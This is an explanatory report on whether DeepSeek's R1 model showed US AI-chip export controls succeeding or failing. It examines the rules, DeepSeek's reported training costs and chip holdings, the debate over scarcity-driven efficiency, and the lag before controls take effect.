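# Did DeepSeek show that US chip export controls work or fail?

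## The chip controls, DeepSeek R1 and what was disputed

US export controls bar the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence from Washington. They also cover the machines and memory that chipmakers need to produce those chips. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has changed it several times since. On 20 January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, an AI model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model whose final training run, by the company's own account, had cost under $6 million. Critics of the controls took this as proof that they had failed. Defenders answered that limited access to chips still held back Chinese AI and that the controls had hardly begun to take effect.

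### What AI chips do

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images on a screen, does many of these multiplications at once. It therefore suits AI better than an ordinary processor, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In this debate, "AI chip" nearly always means a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia.

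Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of text through thousands of chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The work is split across the chips, so they must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave fast processors idle. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer users. The chip must keep fetching weights from memory as it produces each fragment of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

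More computing power (compute) generally produces a better model. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also need chips after training. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, which they note also produces synthetic data, text that one model writes to train the next. A company short of chips may therefore train one good model but struggle to serve it widely or improve it quickly.

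### The rules in force when R1 appeared

In late August 2022 the US government sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting shipments of certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered only chips that had both a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second on their links to other chips and a processing score of at least 4800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4800. Exporting such a chip to China requires a licence, and officials start from a presumption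 of refusal for most applications.

The rule covered only chips that reached both the processing and link-speed limits. Nvidia therefore couldn't sell China the A100 or its successor, the H100, but it could sell the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023), the revised rule drops link speed as a test. It controls chips that reach the old processing score or exceed a new limit on "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of the chip. The density limit stops sellers from avoiding the controls by supplying several small, strong chips in place of one large one. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the rule also controls chips at lower densities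 if they score between 2400 and 4800. Officials added this band because such chips were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

Nvidia then offered China the H20. A commentary in The Wire China puts the chip's computing performance at 6.7 times lower than the H100's, which is a serious disadvantage in training. Its memory does not have the same weakness, and Heim and Huang considered the H20 highly capable for inference.

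On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced the next controls, which covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The same package restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, to the government's trade blacklist. These measures mainly affected China's own chip production, since a Chinese designer such as Huawei needs the memory to build a competitive AI chip. The H20, which comes with such memory already fitted, stayed legal. Heim and Huang thought this was inconsistent and wanted it addressed.

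| Nvidia chip | What it is | Sale to China from October 2022 | Sale to China from October 2023 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | The leading AI chip before the H100 | Barred | Barred |
| H100 | Full version of the Hopper generation | Barred | Barred |
| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips | Legal | Barred |
| H20 | Hopper chip with much less processing power | Not yet on offer | Legal |

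In its last weeks the Biden administration added two more rules. One required chip factories to check their customers more closely, after reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies for Huawei. The other, the "diffusion framework", regulated the sale of AI chips worldwide. Both came too late to affect the training of R1.

Officials stated the purpose of the controls in military terms. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and named nuclear weapons, intelligence collection and surveillance. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adds that China wants advanced AI to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The December 2024 announcement lists two primary objectives: "slowing the PRC's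 development of advanced AI" that could change warfare, and impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry. The bureau did not promise to prevent Chinese labs from ever building a strong model, and it set no target in months or chips for judging the policy.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm. Firms that compete to trade a few billionths of a second sooner often run their own data centres and work obsessively to make their machines more efficient, and High-Flyer was among the leaders in China. In 2023 it set up DeepSeek to pursue artificial general intelligence, backing it with money and computers. Gregory Allen tells this history in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic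 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

DeepSeek published V3, its base model, in December 2024. R1 is V3 with a second stage of training, in which the developer gives the model problems in mathematics, science or programming that have checkable answers and rewards correct ones. The model learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning model" with o1 in September 2024. R1 was the first to publicly match or nearly match o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and coding, according to *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025). That put DeepSeek about four months behind OpenAI. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights. It charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases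 of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. According to Taboga, investors reasoned that if a company could train and run such a model so cheaply, the world would need fewer AI chips than they had assumed.

### The two sides and their interests

Critics, including Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) and the law professor Angela Zhang, argued that the controls had not held China back and had pushed its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Defenders, chiefly Amodei, Jack Clark, Heim and Allen, argued that chip supply still limited Chinese AI and that the controls take time to have an effect, so a model released in January 2025 was weak evidence against them.

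Analysts at the same institution sometimes disagreed. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described R1 as arriving "contrary to what export controls promised", while Allen, also at CSIS, defended the policy. He agreed with critics, however, that the first version of the rules was flawed.

Several of these people and organisations had something to gain. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and Clark is its co-founder and head of policy, the title he gave a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). Rules that keep chips from Chinese rivals help their company. Amodei writes that he does not see DeepSeek as an adversary and that his concern is the government it answers to. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips. Its disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, though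 that sum includes products with little use in AI. According to CSIS, however, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in those years, so other customers were waiting for any it did not ship to China.

The think tanks have a less direct financial stake. Brookings discloses Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as donors, all very large buyers of AI chips, and states that donations do not influence its findings. Heim led research on compute at the policy institute RAND, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, an author profile. Allen told Congress in his testimony, CSIS's *DeepSeek*, that he had worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department before he joined CSIS. Interests of this kind matter most where a claim rests on private knowledge, as when Amodei describes what Anthropic's models cost to train, and less for chip thresholds and release dates, which anyone can check.

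### Four meanings of "work"

Much of the dispute over whether the controls "worked" arose because people used the word to mean at least four different results.

The most demanding standard is that no Chinese lab gets near the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time. One good model is enough to show that the controls failed this standard, and R1 was a good model. CSIS reports that three other Chinese labs also announced models around then that they claimed could match o1. Some defenders of the controls readily conceded the point. Ball thought it was always unlikely that the controls would stop an individual company from reaching a given benchmark score, partly because a lab can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Clark (2025) ran the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed" in *Import AI 397*. But Ball recalls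 that some observers did expect Chinese companies to be far behind after more than two years of controls, so the critics had not invented the standard.

A milder test is whether the controls delayed Chinese labs. This is closer to the official wording of December 2024 but much harder to apply. Amodei judged V3 to be near the level of American models seven to ten months older, but differences in money or talent, or a later start, could explain that gap as well as a shortage of chips could. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing where Chinese labs would have stood with an unrestricted supply. Allen considers it entirely possible that China would have been ahead of the United States, but nobody can observe that alternative or infer it from R1's test scores.

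Others judge the controls by how many chips China has in total. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the controls are less about individual projects than about China's aggregate resources for training AI. Ball likens compute to energy, and argues that economic and military benefits come from serving a model to millions of people, which takes far more chips than creating it does. Amodei judges the controls by whether they keep China from getting millions of chips, and doubts that anyone designed them to keep out a few tens of thousands. People who hold this view have to explain why the total matters so much if a few thousand chips are enough for a model near the frontier. They point to deployment and to the much larger training runs they expect in future.

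Export controls can create the shortage they aim for and still backfire. Brookings argues that scarcity fosters innovation. In its view, Chinese engineers learned to train models efficiently because they had to, and once China makes its own leading chips, which Brookings regards as inevitable, it will have both the chips and the better methods. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. CSIS observes that every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already pursuing efficiency because it saves money. The critics have a stronger case on chipmaking in one respect, because the US government made it an objective to weaken China's chip industry, and if the controls end up strengthening that industry, they will have failed by the government's own standard.

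Whether the hardware behind V3 shows that the controls worked depends on what they were meant to do. Heim and Huang wrote that Americans should be very glad DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 H800 chips and not on 200,000 B200s, Nvidia's latest generation. If the aim was to keep every Chinese lab away from the frontier, the controls failed, because a modest number of deliberately weakened chips was enough. They look like a success if the aim was to keep China's total compute small, since DeepSeek used a hundredth as many chips, of an older type. This comparison is a little generous to the controls. Nvidia had only just begun to ship its new generation, so American labs were not training on 200,000 B200s at the end of 2024 either. The largest cluster in the world the following March, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, ran on 200,000 of the older H100s. The size of one training run also doesn't show how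 many chips DeepSeek owned, or how many there were in China.

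## What DeepSeek's reported training cost shows

The figure of under $6 million comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The work took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At $3 an hour, the total would have been $8.4 million. The GPU-hours are more informative than the dollar figure because they measure how much computing the run needed.

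### What the figure includes and leaves out

DeepSeek spent nearly all the GPU hours on pre-training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It used the rest to train the model to handle longer documents and answer usefully.

DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the cost appeared in material accompanying the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely by trial and error, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips.

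| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang add that it excludes staff time, data purchases and infrastructure setup. The R1 figures omit trials that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model. DeepSeek also used distillation from an early R1-series model to train some of V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 GPU hours of V3 post-training are far too few to include training that earlier model.

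So the $6 million is roughly what the final runs would cost a company that already had the methods, the data and a working cluster. Finding the methods cost more, though DeepSeek has not published how much. Amodei values the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned at about $1 billion. Allen told Congress that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms were said to need, because the two sums cover different things.

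### Whether the claimed hardware could do the job

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding a larger or better cluster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked this by calculating how much computation V3 required. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. 2,048 H800s running at full speed for the 55 days of pre-training could have performed more than four times as many, so DeepSeek needed only about 23% of the chips' peak performance. Epoch AI considered that level unspectacular and wrote that, if anything, the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

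*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using general formulas that relate a model's size to the computation needed to train it. The formulas give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), University of Virginia researchers write that they cannot confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but calculate that its methods would achieve the reported efficiency on those chips. They found no technical evidence that the company had got round the controls. A firmer test would require buying H800s and repeating the work, which they thought would be slow and expensive.

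These calculations make the figure believable but don't prove it. Anyone can check V3's size, because DeepSeek published the weights, but the amount of training text is the company's own number. Such estimates can also be rough. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reasoning stage cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could have lowered DeepSeek's costs, and a count of GPU-hours would not reveal it. The Virginia researchers think it likely that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a strong American model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepSeek told the referees of the peer-reviewed paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that V3's web data would have contained AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out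 copying but said other labs' replications suggest that DeepSeek's method works without it. That evidence concerns the reasoning stage, and it remains unknown how much V3 benefited from other companies' models.

### How the cost compares with American models

Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page covering the whole model family. That is 11 times V3's total, and the H100 has faster chip-to-chip links than the GPU DeepSeek used. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, Meta's hours would cost about $62 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

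Much of the difference comes from one design choice. Llama is a "dense" model, which uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which divides most of its weights among many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model. That tenfold difference is nearly as large as the gap in chip time. DeepSeek did not invent the mixture of experts, but it pushed the design further than others had. Llama is a rather flattering comparison for V3 because Meta had chosen a design that needs much more computation.

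Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that Anthropic released in 2024 and that he says cost "a few $10M's" to train. On that basis, V3 was several times cheaper to train, far short of the hundredfold or thousandfold saving that some headlines implied.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei then argues that even this saving was normal. The scaling curve relates the money spent on training to the quality of the model. Engineering improvements shift the curve, and he calls the size of each shift a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a model that would have cost $10 million to train costs $5 million. He reports that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often with multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10.

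He guesses that together such gains cut the cost of a given level of quality about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. Amodei also judges V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that an American lab could have matched V3 for half of what those models cost. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as they did.

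Suppose an American model cost $40 million to train, an illustrative figure within Amodei's "few $10M's". If training costs fall 4x a year, a model of the same quality would cost $10 million a year later, and one half as far along the scaling curve would cost $5 million. If costs fall 3x a year, that weaker model would cost about $6.7 million. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million is between these two estimates.

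The result depends heavily on its inputs, and Amodei, who runs a competing company, supplied all of them. He introduces the fourfold rate with "I'd guess" and the factor of 2 with "let's say". He knows what Sonnet cost but gives only a vague range. The simplest version of the calculation also assumes a full year of falling costs, although he describes the American models as seven to ten months older than V3.

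| Assumptions, starting from a $40 million model | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|
| 4x a year for one year, V3 worse by a factor of 2 | $5.0 million |
| 3x a year for one year, V3 worse by a factor of 2 | $6.7 million |
| 4x a year for seven to ten months, V3 worse by a factor of 2 | $6.3–8.9 million |
| 4x a year for one year, V3 equally good | $10.0 million |

Outside estimates of the yearly rate are mostly a little lower than Amodei's 4x. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, or about 2.8x a year, and CSIS cites an estimate of 3x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements, including 3.2x a year for the part of the fall in inference prices that comes from better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x. *A Rosetta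 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a much higher median of 10x, but it is based on little data and the paper describes its method as quite unreliable. Amodei's figure appears to include better hardware as well as better algorithms. V3 was trained on a weakened version of a chip that Meta was already using, so the estimates for algorithms alone, around 3x, are the fairer comparison.

The factor of 2 is harder to check. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on graduate-level science (59% against 65%) and on fixing real software faults (42% against 51%), but above it on a set of competition mathematics problems (90% against 78%). There is no standard method for converting these mixed results into a single point on a cost curve, and Amodei concedes that the curve is a crude average.

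Under most reasonable assumptions, V3's training cost was either on the trend or below it by a factor of about two. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. American companies were also producing economical models. OpenAI's later gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). This evidence supports Amodei's claim that V3 did not change the economics of AI, but his argument does not show that the controls were working. The trend made the previous year's best models cheap enough to train on 2,048 weakened chips, which is a problem for any policy meant to keep those models out of reach.

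### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

The critics' strongest argument is that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency. In the Brookings article, John Villasenor argues that plentiful computing power reduces the pressure to use it well. Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies*, writes that the restrictions "had the opposite effect" to the one intended. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) makes the milder claim that outside constraints, some of them imposed by the US, encouraged innovation in areas richer companies had neglected.

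V3's design gives this case some support. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, as Zhao and colleagues explain. A mixture of experts puts heavy demands on links, because the experts sit on different chips and every token must travel to the ones it needs. DeepSeek found that its chips would otherwise spend about as long communicating as computing. It dealt with this in several ways:

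- A scheduling method called DualPipe makes the chips compute on one batch of data while they send and receive another, which hides most of the waiting.
- Each token may go to experts on at most four servers, which limits traffic on the slow network between servers.
- DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid "tensor parallelism", a common technique that splits single multiplications across chips and needs very fast links.
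- The chips did most of their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers where 16 bits are usual, which also reduced the data sent between experts.

However, the slowest connections were between servers, where data moved at 50 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, a standard data-centre network. Even the H800's reduced links inside a server were several times faster. DualPipe and the four-server limit mainly address the bottleneck between servers, which a lab with unrestricted H100s would also face. Avoiding tensor parallelism is more plausibly a response to the controls.

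Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers put more emphasis, relative to other topics, on saving compute, including by compressing models and running them more efficiently. This is a correlation, and it mostly concerns adapting and running models, whereas the dispute over V3 is about training one.

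Allen, writing for CSIS, accepts that the controls made efficiency the most attractive line of research for Chinese companies, but he gives three reasons for denying that this means the policy failed. One is that every leading lab was pursuing efficiency anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that chip scarcity created the efficiency, especially since High-Flyer was pursuing it before the controls existed and V3 was close to the existing trend. It is a weaker answer to the claim that scarcity pushed DeepSeek harder in a direction it was already taking, which Allen partly accepts.

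He also thinks that China might have got further with an unrestricted supply of chips, since before the controls leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as their American rivals. This weakens the critics' inference but doesn't establish the opposite one. Allen supports the point with a remark by Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, which Allen attributes to their use of H800s. In the longer quotation in Heim and Huang, Liang refers to needing twice the computing power, and then to a further twofold gap in how much a model learns from its data. These look like weaknesses in training methods. If so, the remark is poor evidence about chips, but it also weakens the critics' case, because it means that scarcity had not made Chinese labs more efficient than foreign ones.

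Allen also argues that the chips Nvidia could not ship to China went mostly to American companies. That is relevant to the relative strength of the two countries, but not to whether scarcity leads to efficiency. The argument is also weaker for the first year of the controls, when Nvidia was still selling H800s to China in large numbers.

A stronger objection is that research on efficiency uses a lot of computing power. Engineers must test many ideas, some of them on large models, to find the few that work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes from this that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek learned to use few chips because it first had many. RAND adds that if having less compute produced better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. Scarcity probably shaped some of V3's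 engineering, but the cost figures don't show that DeepSeek would have built a worse model with more chips.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Greater compute efficiency helps small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect" from a "performance effect", and Heim and Huang apply the distinction to DeepSeek. Through the access effect, a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given amount of compute yields a better model, so a developer with a large cluster can reach higher performance than before.

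If a new method doubles efficiency, a lab with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 4,000, and a lab with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000. The larger lab still has fifty times as much effective compute. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and according to CSIS, American companies were soon using them. Large developers may gain more from the same methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that past improvements saved far more compute in big training runs than in small ones, though that result rests largely on older architecture changes and may not hold for DeepSeek's methods.

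If the controls are meant to deny China a fixed capability, such as help with designing a weapon, the access effect steadily weakens them. If training efficiency triples each year, a model of V3's quality, which took 2,048 chips in late 2024, would need only about 230 of the same chips two years later to train in the same 57 days. If the aim is to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones, efficiency gains do much less damage, because the side with more chips can use the same gains to build a better model.

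## Which chips DeepSeek had and whether the controls had taken effect

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but the company and its parent, High-Flyer, had many more. When they got those chips matters for judging the controls, because chips bought before a ban keep working afterwards. A model trained on such chips is therefore weak evidence that the ban failed, while one trained on chips the company smuggled in after the ban would be much stronger evidence.

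### The A100s and H800s

High-Flyer was buying chips for research long before the controls. By Liang's account, it had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its second large computer, Firefly II, held about 10,000 A100s, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article in the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a post by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, dates that purchase to 2021. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had the chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. Either way, High-Flyer bought them before the first US notices to Nvidia in August 2022. Liang does not seem to have been stockpiling against a ban. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he compared the purchase to buying a piano, saying he could afford it and had people who were eager to play.

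The H800s were legal too. Nvidia announced the chip in March 2023, and on 23 October the US government told the company to stop exporting it immediately, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s openly for about seven months.

DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on these chips. Some Chinese news reports claimed that it had used H100s for R1. If it had, it would have had a reason to lie, because Nvidia could never legally sell H100s to China. But V3's design suits chips with slow links, which the analyst Ben Thompson considers strong evidence that DeepSeek told the truth.

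### How the 2022 rule let the H800 through

In his report for CSIS, Allen explains how a near-equivalent of the H100 stayed on sale for so long. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected the October 2022 rule to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. The officials realised Nvidia might design a new chip that stayed under one of the rule's two limits, but assumed this would take several years.

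They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Its chips contain electrical fuses, which the company can blow to switch off parts with manufacturing defects. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips without reducing their processing power, and sold them to China as the A800. The H800 took minor re-engineering. Both chips were so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle the originals, according to reporting by The Information that Allen cites.

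Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the gap in the rule by December 2022, and RAND dates the discovery earlier, to a month after the rule came out. Nvidia announced the H800, the chip used to train V3, in March 2023, so it went on sale after officials knew about the gap. They didn't close the gap until October 2023.

This makes R1 fairly direct evidence that the 2022 rule failed. Officials wanted to hold China to 2017 technology, but DeepSeek built a model close to the frontier on chips that the rule allowed Nvidia to sell. Allen accepts this. R1 is much weaker evidence about the October 2023 rule, which banned the H800.

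### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million, though they say they are confident of a lower figure, more than $500 million. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading as well as AI.

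| Chip | Reported number | Sale to China | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 10,000 | Legal when High-Flyer bought them | Press reports and Liang's interviews |
| H800 | About 10,000 | Legal from March to October 2023 | SemiAnalysis; DeepSeek reports using 2,048 for V3 |
| H20 | About 30,000 | Still legal in January 2025 | SemiAnalysis, as CSIS reports it |
| H100 | About 10,000 | Never legal | SemiAnalysis |

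SemiAnalysis based its estimate of 50,000 chips on anonymous industry sources, according to CSIS. Many others cite the same figure, but most were repeating this estimate, and not always correctly. Heim and Huang gave it as 50,000 H800s, which DeepSeek could have bought legally. Amodei first gave it as 50,000 H100s, which were barred from sale to DeepSeek, and later corrected himself.

The total of 50,000 chips also overstates the stock's computing power. RAND puts an H20's processing power at less than a sixth of an H100's, so 30,000 H20s are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s in training. Together, the 50,000 chips had as much computing power as about 24,500 H100s.

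If DeepSeek imported 10,000 H100s, somebody smuggled them. Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant", but Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. The statement could also be true of V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek kept banned chips for other purposes. DeepSeek could also have rented chips in a data centre abroad and used them remotely, which the controls did not cover. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek had "access to" the chips and places them in more than one location, so DeepSeek may have rented some of the H100s.

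Smuggling on the necessary scale was possible by 2024, though that does not show that DeepSeek bought smuggled chips. CSIS found no public evidence of large operations before October 2023, but in mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Amodei valued DeepSeek's whole stock of 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, an average of $20,000 a chip. Ten thousand H100s would therefore cost at least $200 million, about as much as two of those networks had handled.

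A later statement by Liang does not fit the SemiAnalysis estimate well. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang Yushuo, July 2026) reports the minutes of an investor meeting at which Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. According to a longer transcript on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, the company had rather little computing power the year before. If those figures are right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents until mid-2026, less than half of what SemiAnalysis's estimate implies for early 2025.

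DeepSeek has confirmed neither document, and Liang had reason to stress scarcity to investors. In the transcript he also says the company started without many chips, which is hard to reconcile with High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, though he may not have been counting chips that belonged to High-Flyer. Still, his numbers are consistent with DeepSeek having somewhat under 10,000 H800s and few or no H100s, which would have been plenty for V3 and R1.

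### Whether the V3 cluster broke the supercomputer rule

IFP argues that DeepSeek's cluster was probably unlawful even if Nvidia sold every chip in it legally. A separate US rule forbids exporting many chips to China for use in a "supercomputer". The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 petaflops in single precision (200 million billion 32-bit operations per second), or 100 in double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

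IFP does the calculation only for the H20, about 2,700 of which would reach the limit at 74 trillion operations per second each. The H800 has the same processing power as the H100, which is 6.7 times the H20's. On that basis, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could perform about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. They would also fit in the space, since IFP estimates that 338 eight-chip servers take up about 15,300 cubic feet and DeepSeek needed only 256 servers.

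However, the result depends on what counts as single precision. IFP uses the chips' speed in TF32, a format that shortens 32-bit numbers so the chip can multiply them faster. Nvidia rates the H800 at about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the whole cluster reaches 137 petaflops, which is under the limit. The rule also applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the chips are for the forbidden use. IFP's claim is therefore arguable at best. If it is right, the government already had a rule against the V3 cluster and did not enforce it, a failure unrelated to the date of the H800 ban.

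### The lag argument

Heim and Huang argue that R1 came too early to be a fair test of the controls. A ban stops new sales, but companies keep the chips they already own. In January 2025, Chinese companies were still running data centres that they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions. Heim and Huang count real restrictions only from October 2023, because the 2022 rule had allowed sales of the H800.

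In their view, the test of the controls comes when those data centres need upgrading or expanding. American companies were already building sites for hundreds of thousands of chips and could fill them with Nvidia's latest chips, which Chinese companies could not legally do. If the next generation of AI models takes 100,000 chips to train, a Chinese lab will not be able to train one on its old chips.

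Heim and Huang also distinguish the chips needed for a single training run from those needed by a whole industry. It is very hard to keep a couple of thousand chips from a determined company. Serving users, testing ideas and generating synthetic data take far more chips, so a shortage would hamper that work even if training runs stopped growing.

The dates support them on the October 2023 rule. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, according to Amodei, so its H800s were at most 21 months old and far from obsolete. American labs were not yet a chip generation ahead either, and most buyers would have to wait until late 2025 for Blackwell, the successor to Hopper, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

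Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls only until the old chips wear out or fall behind, but slow officials can keep giving companies time to build new stocks. According to IFP, the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The H20 was still on sale, and DeepSeek could rent computing power at home and abroad. Chinese companies could therefore put off the test of the controls for as long as they could expand by such routes. Heim and Huang acknowledge many of these loopholes, but the loopholes still weaken any prediction that the controls will start to hurt simply because time passes.

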